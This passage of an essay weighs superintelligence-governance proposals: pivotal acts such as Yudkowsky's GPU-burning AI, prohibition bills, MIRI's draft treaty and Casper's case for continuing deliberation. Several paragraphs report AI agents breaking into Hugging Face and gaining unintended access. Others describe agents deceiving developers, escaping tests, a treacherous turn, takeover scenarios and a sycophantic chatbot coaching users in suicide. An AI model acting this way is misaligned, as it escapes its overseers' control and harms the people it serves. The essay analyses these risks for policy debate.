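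Part of this complaint is a psychological claim, which two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant in the treatment groups saw five news headlines with short opening texts on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group saw none. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, and in the later studies also how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. The first two studies had 3,000 participants each. The third had 4,800 and repeated measurements from the first two.

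| Rating | Effect of existential-risk headlines when first measured | Effect in the third study |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

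The labels account for the number of hypotheses tested. If talk of extinction made people care less about present harms, the last three rows should show clear negative numbers. Only one number is negative, and that effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever headlines they had read.

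This is good evidence that brief exposure doesn't distract individuals, but much weaker evidence about governments. Survey participants can rate every danger ten out of ten, whereas a parliament that spends a week on one bill has a week less for the others. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

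The evidence about institutions is patchier. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point to California, where the governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but the California record is easy to check. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased text from training data might not help prevent a takeover.

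Research on extinction had not crowded out other AI safety research by late 2023. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and a colleague examined 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical fixes. But *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses these findings to argue against putting extinction first. Kasirzadeh accepts existential risk as a legitimate subject and has worked on it herself, but she objects that lawmakers may never agree on the probability of extinction, whereas they can agree now that autonomous cars should obey speed limits. She also thinks that visible successes of this kind would make it easier to win support for longer-term work.

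Experts don't agree on a ranking. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three AI risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5%, while dangerous capabilities got 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. The question covered only five years, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2040 had no reason to choose the risks it would bring.

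The accusation of self-interest is weaker than it seems. Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products, since alarming the public invites regulation. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. A cynic could answer that the request makes Anthropic look responsible and requires nothing of it until its rivals agree, but a company can profit from a warning that is true.

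Critics can have interests too. Butterick (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over generative AI, dismissed extinction scenarios in *Big AI to humanity* as "primarily a vessel for fear" and said they don't point to realistic policies. Yet he called it plausible that an AI could hack its way out of confinement, and said this was already happening.

The moral part of this objection holds however far AI advances, because a person whom faulty software has wrongly accused of fraud has the same claim to help whether or not a superintelligence is coming. However, the line between present and speculative harms has blurred, since the Hugging Face break-in was both a real crime against a company and a small example of lost control. Bengio also noted that people rarely tell climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of children in forced labor. His comparison shows that a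 society can discuss two problems at once, but it doesn't settle which should get the next million dollars. The priority claim is only that superintelligence belongs among the century's central challenges, so someone can accept it and still spend that million on present harms.

### Whether intelligence can explode, and whether it brings power

Other critics doubt the mechanism Good proposed. The philosopher David Thorstad, who also disputes how valuable it is to reduce existential risks, argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that research gets harder as it advances. Sustaining the historical growth in chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argued that bottlenecks limit growth. If AI did 90% of a research project instantly but the other 10% still needed experiments at the old speed, the project would finish ten times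 faster, and a more intelligent AI would not speed it up further.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned the bottleneck into a formula. In his model a researcher picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of all ideas would work, the chance of picking one that works is

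β + (1 − β) × r

In a field where 1% of ideas work, a superintelligence with β = 0.9 picks a working idea 90.1% of the time, while an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 does so 10.9% of the time, making the superintelligence about 8.3 times faster. However rare good ideas become, its advantage can't exceed nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1). It also has to wait for test results. In Luuk's simulations, physical tests took 100 times as long as digital ones, and even an agent that chose ideas perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

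The nine-fold limit depends heavily on how good the ordinary researcher is. When Luuk lowered that researcher's β to 0.009, the limit rose to 100 and the simulated advantage reached 55. The model also assumes that intelligence affects only which idea to test, but a brilliant scientist might invent a quicker test or run a simulation that makes most tests unnecessary. Luuk accepts that the bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital fields, and much of AI research is digital.

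Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up this research. Anthropic commissioned a report from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. According to Salvaggio's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would have made 1.2 years' worth of progress without AI and made 2 years' worth with it, or about two-thirds more. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report.

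A gain of two-thirds is much smaller than an explosion, but it is evidence against the prediction that diminishing returns would have slowed the field by now. Thorstad could still be right about later progress, since a field can speed up for years before it reaches a limit.

The priority claim does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Its first premise is that someone may build superintelligence this century, and steady progress over 30 years could produce the same machine as a sudden leap. Slower progress would give people more chances to notice and correct mistakes, which is a reason to lower one's estimate of the danger but not to dismiss it.

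Some skeptics accept that AI could become superintelligent but doubt that it would gain power as a result. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and remarked that Einstein was neither rich nor powerful. Other researchers, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips as people depend on plants for oxygen. It could not safely get rid of people until the whole economy ran without human labor, and people could refuse to automate the economy that fully.

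Swoboda and colleagues replied that a superintelligence would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could make money on the financial markets and manipulate people into helping it. This reply relies too much on the definition of superintelligence. Being better at persuasion than any human doesn't mean being able to persuade anyone of anything. Similarly, a chess grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a competent amateur. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent and obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. They didn't need a desire to dominate, because access to more systems helped with their task. The incident weakens the claim that intelligence without a body is harmless, but doesn't show that an AI could run a chip factory against its owners' wishes.

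Luuk's simulations also suggest that requiring outside authorization can limit how much power a superintelligence gains from its intelligence. When he added steps that needed such authorization, the superintelligence's advantage in the digital world fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. He concluded that governments should concentrate on restricting what AI systems can do and what they can find out. Doing that before superintelligence exists is superintelligence safety work, so his doubts about fast growth support some of the spending that the priority claim recommends.

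### Whether safety work would come too early

If superintelligence is far off, people working on its safety now may be solving the wrong problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. The history of safety research offers some support for this view. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, few people expected leading AI systems to grow out of programs that predict the next word. Some of the mathematics that safety researchers were developing at the time has found little use in today's models.

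Bengio answers that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, while laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. A government that waits for an exact description of superintelligence may get one only after a company has built it. Kasirzadeh answers instead that safety engineering has always grown step by step. Early aircraft inspections developed into today's airworthiness rules, and nobody in 1920 needed to imagine a jet airliner to start inspecting planes. Her example supports starting with present systems, but it assumes that people will survive their mistakes and learn from them.

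Even if most of the work turns out to be useless, the rest may justify the cost. The earlier $1 billion example came to $1,250 per expected life saved. If the researchers guessed wrong about the technology and achieved only a tenth of the hoped-for reduction in risk, the cost would rise to $12,500, which is still very cheap.

The objection is stronger against burdensome restrictions than against research. A failed research project wastes a grant, but a mistaken licensing system could shut out new companies and hold back useful products for years. For this reason Narayanan and Kapoor favor measures that would help however AI develops, and that most people who fear superintelligence also want, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government.

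Progress in AI has weakened this objection more than any other, because researchers can now study real agents that deceive their developers or escape from tests. They can measure which safeguards stop these agents, but not yet whether the same safeguards would contain a superintelligence.

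## The view that one decision could settle the matter

Even if superintelligence deserves priority, people still have to decide what would make it safe. Some of those who fear it most think a single decision could solve most of the problem, but they disagree about whether an engineer, a company or a group of governments would make it. Each version works only if certain assumptions hold, and each leaves some work to do after the decision.

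### The first superintelligence decides the outcome

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder could then form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its position. A singleton could be a tyrant, a world democracy, a machine, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

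Whether the first superintelligence would give its owner such an advantage depends on the size of the owner's lead and the speed of the intelligence explosion. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, thought a Chinese company would need roughly that long to catch up if the United States stopped. If getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes one month, the leader finishes five months before its rival starts. If it takes ten years, a six-month lead is only a twentieth of that time, and several projects may reach superintelligence at about the same time. The leader must also be willing to use its advantage. The United States, for example, did not take over the world while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945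 to 1949.

Yudkowsky has a different reason for thinking that everything depends on one moment. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everybody if it were misaligned. Researchers can practice on weaker systems, but good behavior there proves little because, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI may behave well only while it is weak. If their method then fails on an AI powerful enough to kill everybody, nobody will be left to improve it.

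Even if Yudkowsky is right, one company building a safe superintelligence would not be enough, because its competitors would still have to make their own first attempts. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of building one safely, the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 60%. The first company to succeed would have to get the others to use its method or stop them from building anything dangerous.

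A singleton could certainly stop them, but it would still have to decide what to do with the world. If it were a democracy, its citizens would go on arguing and voting, so the single event would not have ended deliberation. If it were a machine with fixed goals, nobody could correct whatever its builders had overlooked.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

A pivotal act is a single act, by one person, institution or AI system, that is large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. Yudkowsky's usual example is having a powerful AI "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train AI models. He argues that nothing milder would work. An AI too weak to be dangerous might write excellent articles about AI risk, but the articles wouldn't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. An AI that could stop every other laboratory would itself be dangerous.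 A pivotal act therefore can't replace alignment, because somebody must first have an AI they can trust with that much power.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that no weak act would be enough, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argued that a company known to be planning a strong enough act would frighten its rivals into racing to carry out their own. The company would also need employees who were willing to destroy other people's property and ignore national borders. Its chief executive might reasonably worry that one of them would leave with the AI on a thumb drive and act on their own idea of the greater good.

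Critch preferred a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each bring about part of the change. He imagined an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet much more secure and use electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the equipment and installed it in their own jurisdictions. Critch thought the process would be safer and more practical, though he did not predict that humanity would manage it.

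Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Another commenter asked what an emitter in the United States would do about a suspected rogue AI in China. These questions show that dividing the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion, though it does mean that more people have consented to it. A government that installs emitters on its own territory has agreed to the risk, but a government whose chips were melted by a foreign company may well retaliate.

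Defenders of pivotal acts also object to ruling them out in advance. One reader of Critch's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted to compare every option and choose a process only if it seemed most likely to succeed. In the discussion of *Pivotal acts means something specific*, another contributor answered the complaint that history contains no pivotal acts by arguing that human-level AI would itself be new, so past events are a poor guide to what it could do.

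That answers the objection that a pivotal act is impossible, but it doesn't show that the effect would last. If an AI burned every GPU, the chip factories would still be there. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the supply chain disappeared too, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed to train a superintelligence. A decade would be extremely valuable, but afterward somebody would have to destroy the new chips too or persuade everyone not to misuse them.

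### Prohibition

Governments could try to prevent superintelligence openly, by law. The Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence letter from October 2025, calls for a ban until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organizers' own polling found that 64% of people agreed and 5% supported the status quo.

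Under these conditions, governments must not lift the ban until scientists and the public are satisfied, but they don't have to lift it then. Somebody would still have to decide whether 70% of scientists is a broad consensus, which scientists count, and whether the public means the citizens of one country or of the whole world. If the consensus collapsed after the ban ended, governments would need to decide whether to reinstate the ban.

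Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called a prohibition the only solution in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (*Persuasion*, June 2026). He argued that no method of controlling a superintelligence is in sight, and that even if someone found one, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition that would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to develop it. He thinks a ban is enforceable because a few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centers are visible from space.

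Miotti also warned that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. He offered this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a problem for his treaty. If algorithms and chips keep improving after countries sign it, inspectors will eventually have nothing large enough to look for. Those countries would have to restrict the research as well, or keep changing the rules.

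Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The pause would last until a new federal agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The act would also make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the bill's level of support was unclear.

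*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This extends the ban to human-level AI, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers some models already on sale. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A commenter at Persuasion, responding to Miotti, argued that stopping everyone from building superintelligence seems to require an institution with the authority to decide what counts as superintelligence. In the United States, the new agency would presumably decide this. It would also monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence it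 found, so its work would continue even under a permanent ban.

### What MIRI's draft would require

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote a complete draft agreement in November 2025. They regard its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise. Its fifteen articles would work as follows:

1. No member may build superintelligence or permit work that brings it materially closer. Members must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the agreement.
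2. Superintelligence means an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If someone develops AI beyond the agreed limits without permission, the members assume that the aim is superintelligence.
3. The United States and China form an Executive Council, which can admit other countries and acts only by consensus. A technical body runs the agreement from day to day. In an emergency its director-general can change the limits for 30 days without the council's approval.
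4. Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. Any training run above 10²² needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only techniques on an approved list.
5. Within 120 days, each country must find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility open to inspectors.
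6. Monitors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Countries outside the agreement normally can't buy any.
7. Inspectors, cameras and other devices continuously check what the declared chips are doing. If the technical body can't be sure, the owner must switch them off.
8. The technical body bans or monitors research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, help developers evade inspection or improve AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, continues freely.
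9. Each country creates an agency to penalize banned research. American and Chinese officials can interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations.
10. Members use their intelligence services to check on one another, and they protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If the council approves an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country must open it within 24 hours.
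11. A country that another member suspects of cheating must respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can call for sanctions or require the country to give up hardware.
12. As a last resort, a member may sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities to prevent superintelligence, even in a country that never joined.
13. The technical body can test newly trained models to find out whether the limits are still low enough.
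14. The council can amend the agreement by consensus and holds a review conference for all members every three years.
15. The agreement has no end date. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first remove or disable its large chip clusters, and other members may still act against it under article 12.

The limits on training and on chips support each other. A group that secretly kept 16 H100s could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The research ban is meant to keep these limits from weakening over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² after a little over four years, and the same 16 chips could train it in about a week with no approval required.

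The draft also depends on the United States and China both wanting it to work. The council approves inspections by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites, though the other could still spy on them. Scher and colleagues did not think the political will existed.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the draft agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". The draft lets people keep using existing models, because those of August 2025 did not seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. A year later, according to one OpenAI employee, AI was already doing most of the work of training the company's experimental models. Once existing models can do AI research, stopping new training runs is no longer enough. Inspectors would also have to check what the old models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider harder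 and more invasive.

If the two governments signed anyway, they would still have to appoint a director-general, approve a list of techniques and keep a register of chips that every member must update at least every 90 days. They would also have to decide when to lift the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might do so once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, strong controls on misuse are in place and a globally monitored project can proceed with caution. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

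So the draft would replace a single decision with a permanent institution that few countries control. The council may invite other members to its "deliberative sessions", where they can debate but not vote. This could satisfy someone who accepts only the first half of the deliberation claim, that no single event is enough, but not someone who thinks many parties should take part in the decisions.

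### A crisis as the moment of decision

Governments that won't sign such an agreement in ordinary times might sign one after a disaster. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argue that binding international coordination is nearly impossible under present conditions. The United States doesn't want to constrain its own industry, and China won't accept outside access to confidential models. Better summits can't change these interests, but a crisis might, because it makes inaction more damaging, shortens the time for decisions and weakens the people who would normally block them.

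Their examples include the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to international agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had previously prevented. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and adopted stricter rules for banks. The chance does not last, because attention moves on and the interests that opposed change recover. Wilkinson and colleagues think that the result depends on four things:

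- whether people see the event as a shared danger or as one organization's failure
- whether somebody has recognized authority to act
- whether channels for coordination already exist
- whether the main players' incentives point the same way

They therefore want governments to write treaties in advance, with agreed "red lines", and to give AI safety institutes formal emergency powers. The authorities would currently start from a weak position. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the biggest data-center companies' 2026 capital spending at $527 billion.

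The break-in at Hugging Face a few months after the paper came out was a small test of Wilkinson and colleagues' theory. Governments responded with warnings and voluntary commitments but no binding treaty. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since nobody died and no treaty was ready to sign. The framing may also have mattered, because an official who blames the break-in on one company's poor cybersecurity has much less reason to want a treaty than one who sees it as the first sign of a general loss of control.

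The plan works only if the crisis is bad enough to change governments' minds but mild enough to leave those governments in place, and nobody can arrange that. A superintelligence that escaped control might leave no second chance, which is why Scher and colleagues say its creation cannot happen "even once". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Wilkinson and colleagues don't recommend waiting either, and preparing a treaty makes sense whether or not a disaster comes.

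A chance for an agreement can also come without a disaster. Leicht recalls in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War, until the Washington Naval Treaty paused it in 1922. By that time Britain was too short of money to keep building warships, and the United States saw little use for a bigger fleet. He doubts that incentives will align this way for an agreement to prevent AI dangers in advance.

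In the cases that Wilkinson and colleagues admire, the crisis produced organizations and rules that outlasted it. The Financial Stability Board, for example, gave governments a place to keep working on financial safety, which its creation in 2009 did not settle.

### Stopping first

Supporters of a ban can accept that it would leave years of decisions to make. They can reply that its purpose is to make those decisions possible, since people can deliberate about superintelligence only while nobody has built one. Scher and colleagues add that leaders can shorten a long halt if alignment turns out to be easy, but can't take back a decision to allow a superintelligence. They expect that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence and wouldn't need to consult anyone else.

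The AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote the AI 2027 scenario, takes a similar view. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that society could use the extra years to get ready and work on the problems superintelligence would bring.

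This is a good argument about the order in which to do things, but it implies that a ban would not settle the matter. It also makes a halt sound easier to undo than it would be under MIRI's draft. Because the council needs consensus to loosen the rules, either the United States or China could keep them in force indefinitely, long after most scientists thought it safe to continue. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI in the meantime. A halt prolonged in this way might itself become a lock-in, though a far less terrible one than extinction.

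Governments would also have to agree on the halt, and that could take a lot of deliberation. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. In their illustration of how countries might reach the AI agreement, the two governments first make a joint declaration and share some limited information. They then set up hotlines and make confidential disclosures before negotiating the ban.

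## The view that it takes continuing deliberation among many parties

MIRI's draft would put two governments in charge of every later decision. Supporters of continuing deliberation want many more parties to take part, and they expect the work to continue whether or not anyone signs a treaty. The computer scientist Stephen Casper defended this view in a March 2025 essay, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He thought people in AI safety spent too much effort guessing when the decisive moment would come, since great historical challenges have usually unfolded as a series of developments.

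### Casper's argument

Casper starts from a future in which people have built highly transformative AI and survived it. He then argues in five steps:

1. Either a single coalition monopolizes the technology worldwide, or the technology spreads.
2. A monopoly is unlikely.
3. Once the technology has spread, some developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.
4. Alignment makes an AI serve its operators, so it gives no protection against operators like these.
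5. Safety therefore depends on institutions that keep identifying, studying and debating the risks.

Casper doubts that one party will gain a monopoly, because power is embedded in complex global structures that are hard to overthrow, and because a country able to dominate the world may not do so, as the United States showed in the 1940s. He adds that transformative technologies have always spread. The spread can be slow, though. Nuclear weapons are more than 80 years old and only nine countries have them, partly because of treaties, inspections and export controls. AI is probably harder to contain, since a finished model is a file that can be stolen and copied.

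Some people want to create a monopoly deliberately. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project that would be the only one developing AGI, with safeguards to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. If governments managed this, the project would have no reckless rivals, and Casper's third step would fail. The members would still have much to discuss, because the proposal is meant to avoid locking in major decisions.

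In the fourth and most important step, Casper argues that alignment is enough for safety only if the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible, and if no catastrophe comes from "systemic effects", which arise from interactions among many people and systems. Better alignment might even increase the danger by speeding up development and making misuse more effective. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, likewise concluded that the basic problem is how much power a superintelligence confers, whoever directs it.

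Casper's main comparison is with nuclear technology. He wrote that engineers have virtually solved "nuclear alignment", because reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. The world remains in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. This is a convincing example of a controllable technology that is still dangerous. However, it doesn't show that superintelligence will be controllable, because a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, might choose its own targets.

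### Whether alignment is still necessary

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, raised this problem in the comments on Casper's essay. He first objected that Casper was attacking a view few people held, since most leading alignment researchers also worry about governance. Casper replied that he was judging the field by what it worked on. Byrnes's more serious objection was that if nobody solves alignment, people will eventually have a recipe for summoning powerful "demons" that don't care whether humans live or die. He argued that more and more people will get the recipe, and that using it will be very profitable.

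Byrnes compared alignment to BSL-4, the strictest kind of biological laboratory. Some scientists study dangerous viruses in less secure laboratories, but that doesn't make inventing BSL-4 a waste of time. One group should develop good precautions while another persuades scientists to use them, and a third can campaign against the most dangerous experiments.

Casper agreed that it is good to have BSL-4 laboratories. He said his objection was that frontier companies and their allies gave alignment more attention than its usefulness warranted. But he also thought it more likely than not that people were already good enough at alignment. Byrnes replied that this was a separate claim and needed its own essay.

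Byrnes was right to separate the claim that alignment is insufficient from Casper's claim that it is nearly solved. The case for continuing deliberation requires only the first. If Casper is wrong, even excellent institutions would have no safe design to require of developers, and could only forbid them to build a superintelligence. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic is not close to knowing how to align one is a good reason to think Casper is wrong.

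Casper went further in a June 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, saying he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He also supports a pause in AI development and puts the risk of doom at 5% to 10%. As evidence, he cited three recent failures: OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users so much that it sometimes coached them in suicide, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later undressed people in photographs on request. Casper said researchers had understood the first two problems well enough to prevent them by the end of 2023, and that xAI could have avoided the third by not letting users do it. He expects 10 or 100 AI catastrophes caused by carelessness or malice for each one that surprises a careful and well-meaning developer.

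Three failures by chatbots can't establish that ratio for superintelligence. The Hugging Face break-in is also harder to classify, because the UN panel's default explanation, that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, fits Casper's view well, but its more serious concern about agents that develop their own goals fits Byrnes's.

### What could go wrong with a one-off settlement

Even if Casper's argument about reckless developers is wrong, there are at least five other reasons to doubt that one event could settle the matter, and they don't all support the same kind of institution.

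People keep learning new things about AI, so a rule that is sensible now may be useless in two years. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can control it easily but don't know enough about its harms. By the time they do, society depends on the technology and it is hard to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that young technologies are still changing and that their effects become evident only with large-scale use. For instance, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, though some of that increase probably reflects better reporting.

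Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse because it changes quickly, is opaque and affects many sectors at once. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2023) says the real question about a new technology is when to regulate it, not whether to. A government might avoid part of the dilemma by making rules early and revising them often. MIRI's draft shows why revision matters, since its exemption for existing models looked out of date within about a year.

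New knowledge can also create new dangers. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects people to find some eventually and thinks superintelligence would speed this up. Whether a discovery is ruinous can depend on what people have already built. Long-range missiles, for example, are less dangerous to a country that already has a working missile shield. A treaty can't list discoveries that nobody has made. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the only apparent safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

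A long sequence of decisions can still end in catastrophe. If each of 1,000 decisions has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it every time is about 37%. Continuing governance works much better if most mistakes are survivable and people can correct them.

A second reason is that any major party can defect. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against ballistic missiles. Thirty years later the United States lawfully withdrew because it wanted defenses against other countries. The treaty could not keep a superpower in once its interests had changed. Regular talks might not have kept the United States in either, but they give governments a chance to change the terms before one of them leaves.

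People also disagree about what they want from AI. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems of this kind "wicked", meaning that they resist definitive solution, unlike a chess problem, whose answer can be checked. They argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good, so policies on social problems can't be simply correct or false. For example, a rich country worried about losing control of AI might welcome a proposal to delay advanced AI by ten years, while a poor country hoping for cheap medical diagnosis might think the delay far too harmful, even if the two countries agreed on every probability.

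This argument applies better to some decisions than others. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, and two governments that agree on little else can agree not to build a machine likely to kill them both. They are much less likely to agree on how much risk is acceptable, or on who should own the machine if it turns out to be safe.

Another difficulty is that countries that had no say in a rule may obey it only while they have to. The World Internet Conference report, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, criticizes some countries for seeking strategic advantage through export controls and technological blockades. It says these have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate, and it calls for a framework centered on the United Nations. The contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE,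 Chinese companies with an obvious interest in fewer controls. Still, the criticism shows how a measure that one government considers prudent can look like economic warfare to another.

The problem would be much worse if the first AGI project grew so powerful that it became the world's government in practice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers this possible after a large enough intelligence explosion. It recommends that a coalition of democracies run the project under explicitly interim arrangements, and that countries outside the coalition receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. The benefits might persuade those countries to tolerate the project, but wouldn't give them a vote.

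Finally, the first settlement might be a bad one that nobody can change. The UN Charter gave five countries a permanent veto in the Security Council in 1945, and any amendment needs the approval of all five. At the time, Britain still ruled India and European powers ruled most of Africa, and neither India nor any African country has a permanent seat today.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how the founders of Intelsat, an international organization for communications satellites, began with quick interim agreements. These favored the United States, which had 60.1% of the votes, although important decisions needed a supermajority. In return, the United States had to commit to negotiating definitive agreements later. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole globe by 1969, when the new negotiations began. The definitive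 agreements took effect in 1973. The members could therefore start before settling everything, and the less powerful countries knew when the terms would be renegotiated.

Intelsat is an encouraging example but an easy test, because a failed renegotiation would only have left some countries with worse telephone service. A government that already controlled a superintelligence might decline to renegotiate.

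These reasons can conflict. Quick revision suits a small expert agency, whereas getting consent takes time and many participants. If a rule is easy to change, a mistake in it is less likely to become permanent, but a government that dislikes the rule can also weaken it more easily.

### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

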